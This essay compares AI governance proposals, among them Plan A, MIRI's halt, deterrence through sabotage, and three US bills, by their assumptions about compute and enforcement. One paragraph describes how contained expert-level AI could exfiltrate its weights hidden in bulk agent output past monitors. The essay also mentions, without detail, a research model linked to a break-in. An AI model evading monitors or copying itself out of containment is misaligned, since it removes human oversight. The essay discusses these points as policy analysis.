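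MIRI would halt AI progress until it is safe to continue. The AI Futures Project would instead slow it down and put it under joint American and Chinese control. Its *AI 2040* (2026) presents this recommendation, called Plan A, as a story in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains its main steps on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Companies keep training and selling models in data centres that both governments inspect. A cap on capability rises for both countries at the same time. In the mid-2030s, developers pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

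A rising ceiling is better than a plain halt only if waiting is dangerous too. Alexander worries that the treaty will collapse, that a secret project will catch up, and that dangerous training will become cheap enough for anyone to do. The world would also face other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, for longer without help from better AI. Alexander concludes that the delay should last decades at most.

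The estimate that a secret project would need more than a decade comes largely from two numbers. In the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan says that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in compute would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own successors, by a factor of six. Under these two assumptions, a process that would have taken one year takes 14, which roughly matches the estimate. But the 80% range for the slowdown from a tenfold cut is 3.5 to 8, and at 3.5 the process takes only about six years.

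The pause in the mid-2030s works only if people can contain systems as capable as the best experts. The plan would keep them in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades (25 years for a terabyte of weights at 10 kilobits per second). But a million agents each writing 50 tokens a second, at about two bytes per token, would produce a terabyte of output in under three hours. So either nearly all of that output has to stay inside the data centres, or monitors have to be able to spot weights hidden in it.

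MIRI's president, Nate Soares, doubts that the safety work would succeed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), quotes him as saying that people working with AI systems on this problem would probably settle on wrong answers. Soares still thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop. The disagreement is about how hard it is to make a superintelligence safe, and that estimate affects the choice of regime more than any estimate about chips.

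The two groups also take different positions on risk, mainly because they disagree about whether governments would keep up a longer halt. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. He accepts that risk only because every alternative looks worse to him. Scher and colleagues consider 10% unacceptable.

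### What happens to the computers if the deal fails

Plan A lets the number of chips grow while regulators hold back better algorithms. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), Tom Davidson objects that these extra chips would make a race far more dangerous if the deal broke down, because their owners could quickly switch them from permitted work to building more capable AI.

In the plan, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson assumes each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Developers would also have a stock of ready-to-use published methods that the regulators had banned.

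The AI Futures Project's range of 3.5 to 8, applied to increases in compute, gives a speed-up of 12 to 64 times by 2033 and of 150 to about 4,000 times by 2040. The 2040 figures extend the estimate much too far. As a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out, if an experiment takes a week to show a result, more chips will not shorten the week. A one-day explosion is therefore implausible. But Davidson's objection doesn't depend on one, because governments would also struggle to respond within a few weeks.

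The plan's main answer to this problem is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending coded permission. Either country could therefore shut down the other's chips if it cheated.

Davidson doubts that a government could detect cheating and destroy the chips within days, before the cheater had copied its weights elsewhere. A greater worry is that the government would choose not to. If the United States cheated, China could either destroy both countries' data centres or use its own to race. In 2040, China would have a little over half as much compute as the United States. If the data centres were destroyed, both sides would have to use chips in storage, which would give China only a tenth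 as much compute as the United States. Destroying the data centres would therefore weaken China in the race that followed, and it would also wreck much of China's economy.

Davidson would rather hold hardware steady at first and let algorithms improve slowly, because governments could add chips later if this went badly but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. The AI Futures Project replies that adding chips is safer, because better algorithms also help secret projects. Davidson accepts that growth through hardware has safety benefits, since developers can use large models whose reasoning people can read. The AI Futures Project concedes that a version of the plan that limits compute would address Davidson's concern and be easier to enforce.

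Forecasters could narrow part of this disagreement by measuring how much faster research goes with more chips, but that wouldn't show whether Beijing would carry out its threat. Davidson also fears that Plan A would help China catch up and might end in a global dictatorship. That fear combines a forecast about who would win with a judgement about how bad the result would be.

### Longer halts and tighter limits on chips

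The proposal describes several alternatives, including Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier progress lasting at least a few years. Progress might resume once researchers had better safety methods, reliable lie detectors or ways to raise human intelligence. The proposal says Plan S might even be better than Plan A, but according to Mowshowitz it doesn't recommend Plan S because the halt would be unstable and hard to win support for.

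In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant suggested making a halt stable by destroying chip factories and the machines that equip them. Rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, so a government that left the deal would gain little for a long time. One author replied that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then matter more, because no lawful developer would be far ahead of it. By 2040, the project might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be close to automating AI research.

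The participant answered that most chips break after about five years of use. If so, the secret project would end long before 2040. But at the 10% yearly failure rate assumed earlier, about a third of the chips would still work after ten years. This is one of the few disagreements about a long halt that an ordinary engineering study could largely settle.

Another contributor, who had worked on the scenario, prefers a version called Plan A*, in which governments would severely restrict the supply of chips and let research continue. The contributor thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. The participant who wanted to destroy the factories also thinks governments can control physical objects better than ideas. That participant imagines an Indian company making its model smarter with a technique that its paper describes only vaguely. Rival companies then copy the technique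 before overworked regulators can agree whether it is dangerous. The participant doubts that such regulators could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold.

Plan A* depends on research slowing down when chips are scarce. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments somewhat support this, while Barnett's study of small-scale innovations counts against it. Plan A depends on regulators recognising a dangerous algorithm in time. There is little evidence on either point, but limits on chips are easier to check.

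One critic in the same discussion wants much stricter rules than any of these, including penalties for researchers who share new findings. A member of the project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. They disagree about the importance of free speech and also about how likely a catastrophe is, since the critic puts the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if the major laboratories carry on as they are.

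### Deterring states and denying everyone else

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to deter one another without a signed agreement, through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Terrorists are harder to deter, so the paper proposes nonproliferation to deal with them. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards against misuse.

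Deterrence works only if rivals can find the project, decide to act and disable it before it succeeds. The largest known data centre, with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, would need about 41 days to perform 10^27 operations. If the number of operations required fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years the same site would need less than five days. A project split among hidden sites would take longer, but rivals would have to find every important site. Deterrence is therefore best suited to dangerous training that is slow and easy to detect.

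The proposal's nonproliferation half depends on the assumption that terrorists need advanced chips or stolen weights. That is true while only a few companies have a dangerous model, but not once a developer publishes an equally dangerous model that runs on a few chips.

This approach intrudes much less on researchers and computer owners than MIRI's, but it carries a higher risk of conflict between nuclear powers. People who agree about every chip estimate may still disagree about which approach is better, depending on whether they fear domestic surveillance or war more. MIRI's agreement also allows attacks on data centres, but only in an emergency or after inspections and other remedies have failed.

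### Three American bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals to regulate frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by December 2026. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. The proposals fall between levels 1 and 3 and deal mainly with careless developers.

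Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would be enough only if the regulator could recognise dangerous models case by case and act before they did harm. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which helps if the danger starts at release. It would not have covered the research model behind OpenAI's July break-in.

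The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, covers more of the development process. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Liability is a sensible remedy for accidents that a company can pay for, and the evaluators are there to address accidents too large for that.

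Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fivefold if it shrinks by a factor of 3 each year, and almost 90-fold if it shrinks by a factor of 20. Open developers recently matched a leading model's hacking skills in about four months. A skill that first appeared in a closed American model could therefore be public more than a year before most of the rules began.

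These are weak points only if the sponsors want to stop capabilities from spreading. If the aim is to keep a few American companies from losing control of their own systems, the bills fit the threat fairly well. Even then, the bills are enough only if the first serious accident is survivable or happens after the rules take effect.

### Whether chip controls are oppressive or unworkable

Many people objected to Plan A's controls rather than its forecasts, and some called the controls an Orwellian dystopia or a global panopticon. In July 2026, Alexander answered these critics on Astral Codex Ten by listing what the rules would require. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register and accept inspections. Anyone reselling chips would need permission. Data centres would have to be secure against attack, and those that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their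 training runs.

Alexander compares this with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, pass inspections and record every sale in a database that doctors can see. Patients and doctors put up with extra forms and occasional shortages, but a month's supply costs about $14 and people don't call the system a surveillance state. Alexander estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for burdensome regulation. In January 2026, the US government already required chipmakers to check their customers' identities and physical security, apparently without much protest.

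The comparison is persuasive about the burden of the controls but gives little evidence about whether they would work. Rules for medicines are useful even if some pills go missing, but if 1% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents went missing, the 200,000 lost chips could perform 10^27 operations in about five months. Alexander's case therefore also depends on the estimate that a secret project of that size would take too long to be decisive.

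Alexander accepts that the ban on training new open-weight models is a real loss of freedom. To offset it, Plan A would require companies to publish their research so that others with enough chips could build comparable systems. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander is less confident, because a government could adopt the ban and drop the duty to publish.

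Both sides are concerned about liberty. Critics fear what officials could do with control over chips, while Alexander fears that an unregulated race would leave one company or government with most of the power. Some critics probably value liberty as much as Alexander does but disagree about which threat to it is more likely. Alexander also agrees with the critics that stopping technical progress entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions", and gives this as one reason why the plan should finish within a few decades. Alexander's defence therefore covers chip tracking and inspections, but not the level 6 monitoring of individuals.

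One way to sort these objections is to ask whether the critic would support the plan if its forecasts were right. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the whole scenario implausible and doubts that superintelligence would bring near-omnipotence. Lee is disputing an estimate, and anyone who shares his view should oppose Plan A however mild its inspections are. Séb Krier thinks the plan settles too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, which quotes him, says the opposite is true. This disagreement is also largely about an estimate, in this case of how much planners can foresee.

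Other critics might accept the forecasts and the restrictions but still expect governments not to cooperate. One reader quoted by Mowshowitz can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country. Mowshowitz replies "Not with that attitude" to those who say that America or China would never agree, and asks them to work on an alternative. His reply encourages them but isn't evidence that either country would agree. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's own authors give only a 5% to 20% chance that something like it happens. Alexander expects it to remain politically out of reach until 2028 or 2029, and wants governments to take cheap, reversible steps in the meantime.

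Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) argues that monitoring can show that a signatory has broken a rule but cannot give it a reason to stay in the agreement as leaders and relative power change. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan lacks real procedures for making decisions. These are the strongest of the objections about compliance because better chip tracking would not answer them. They apply at least as strongly to MIRI's agreement, which has clear voting rules but has to last longer and lets either the United States or China veto any decision.

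### The assumptions side by side

In the table, S marks an assumption stated in a proposal and I marks one inferred from the proposal's rules. Plan S has no column because a detailed version would probably look much like MIRI's agreement.

| Estimate | MIRI's agreement | Plan A | Plan A* (limits compute) | *Superintelligence Strategy* | The three US bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the danger | Careless developers and cheating states (S) | Racing developers and cheating states (S) | Same as Plan A (I) | Rogue actors and rival states (S) | Careless companies that mostly obey the law (I) |
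| How many could do it | Eventually anyone, so every state must be covered (S) | Few enough for two governments to control (S) | Same as Plan A (I) | A few states, but many rogue actors if chips or weights spread (I) | A few American companies (I) |
| Dangerous step | Training; current models are safe to use (S) | Training, and use of future open weights (S) | Training (I) | Training by states; use by rogue actors (I) | Release under MONITOR; development as well under SAFE AI (I) |
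| Compute required | Above 10^24 operations with 2025 methods (S) | More than a secret project could supply within a decade (S) | More than a restricted chip supply provides for 15 to 30 years (I) | Enough to need sites that rivals can find (I) | Enough that only large companies matter (I) |
| How fast that falls | 3x a year without research limits (S); about 1.3x or less with them (I) | Regulators can slow it while chips multiply (S) | Scarce chips slow it substantially (S) | Slowly enough for chip controls to keep working (I) | Slowly enough to wait for the rules, 18 months for most of SAFE AI (I) |
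| Chips beyond control | Inspectors can find nearly every cluster above 16 (I) | About 1.5% of the world's stock (S) | Too few to overtake lawful developers (I) | Few, because governments can track advanced chips (S) | Too few to matter (I) |
| Training over many sites | A threat, so research on it must stop (S) | Impossible to do secretly on enough home devices (S) | Same as Plan A (I) | Rivals can sabotage every important site (I) | No obstacle, since the law binds the company (I) |
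| What defenders can absorb | Current AI, but no superintelligence (S) | Expert-level AI in guarded data centres (S) | Gradual improvement in AI (I) | Competition between states, but not terrorists with catastrophic weapons (I) | Any accident before the rules take effect (I) |
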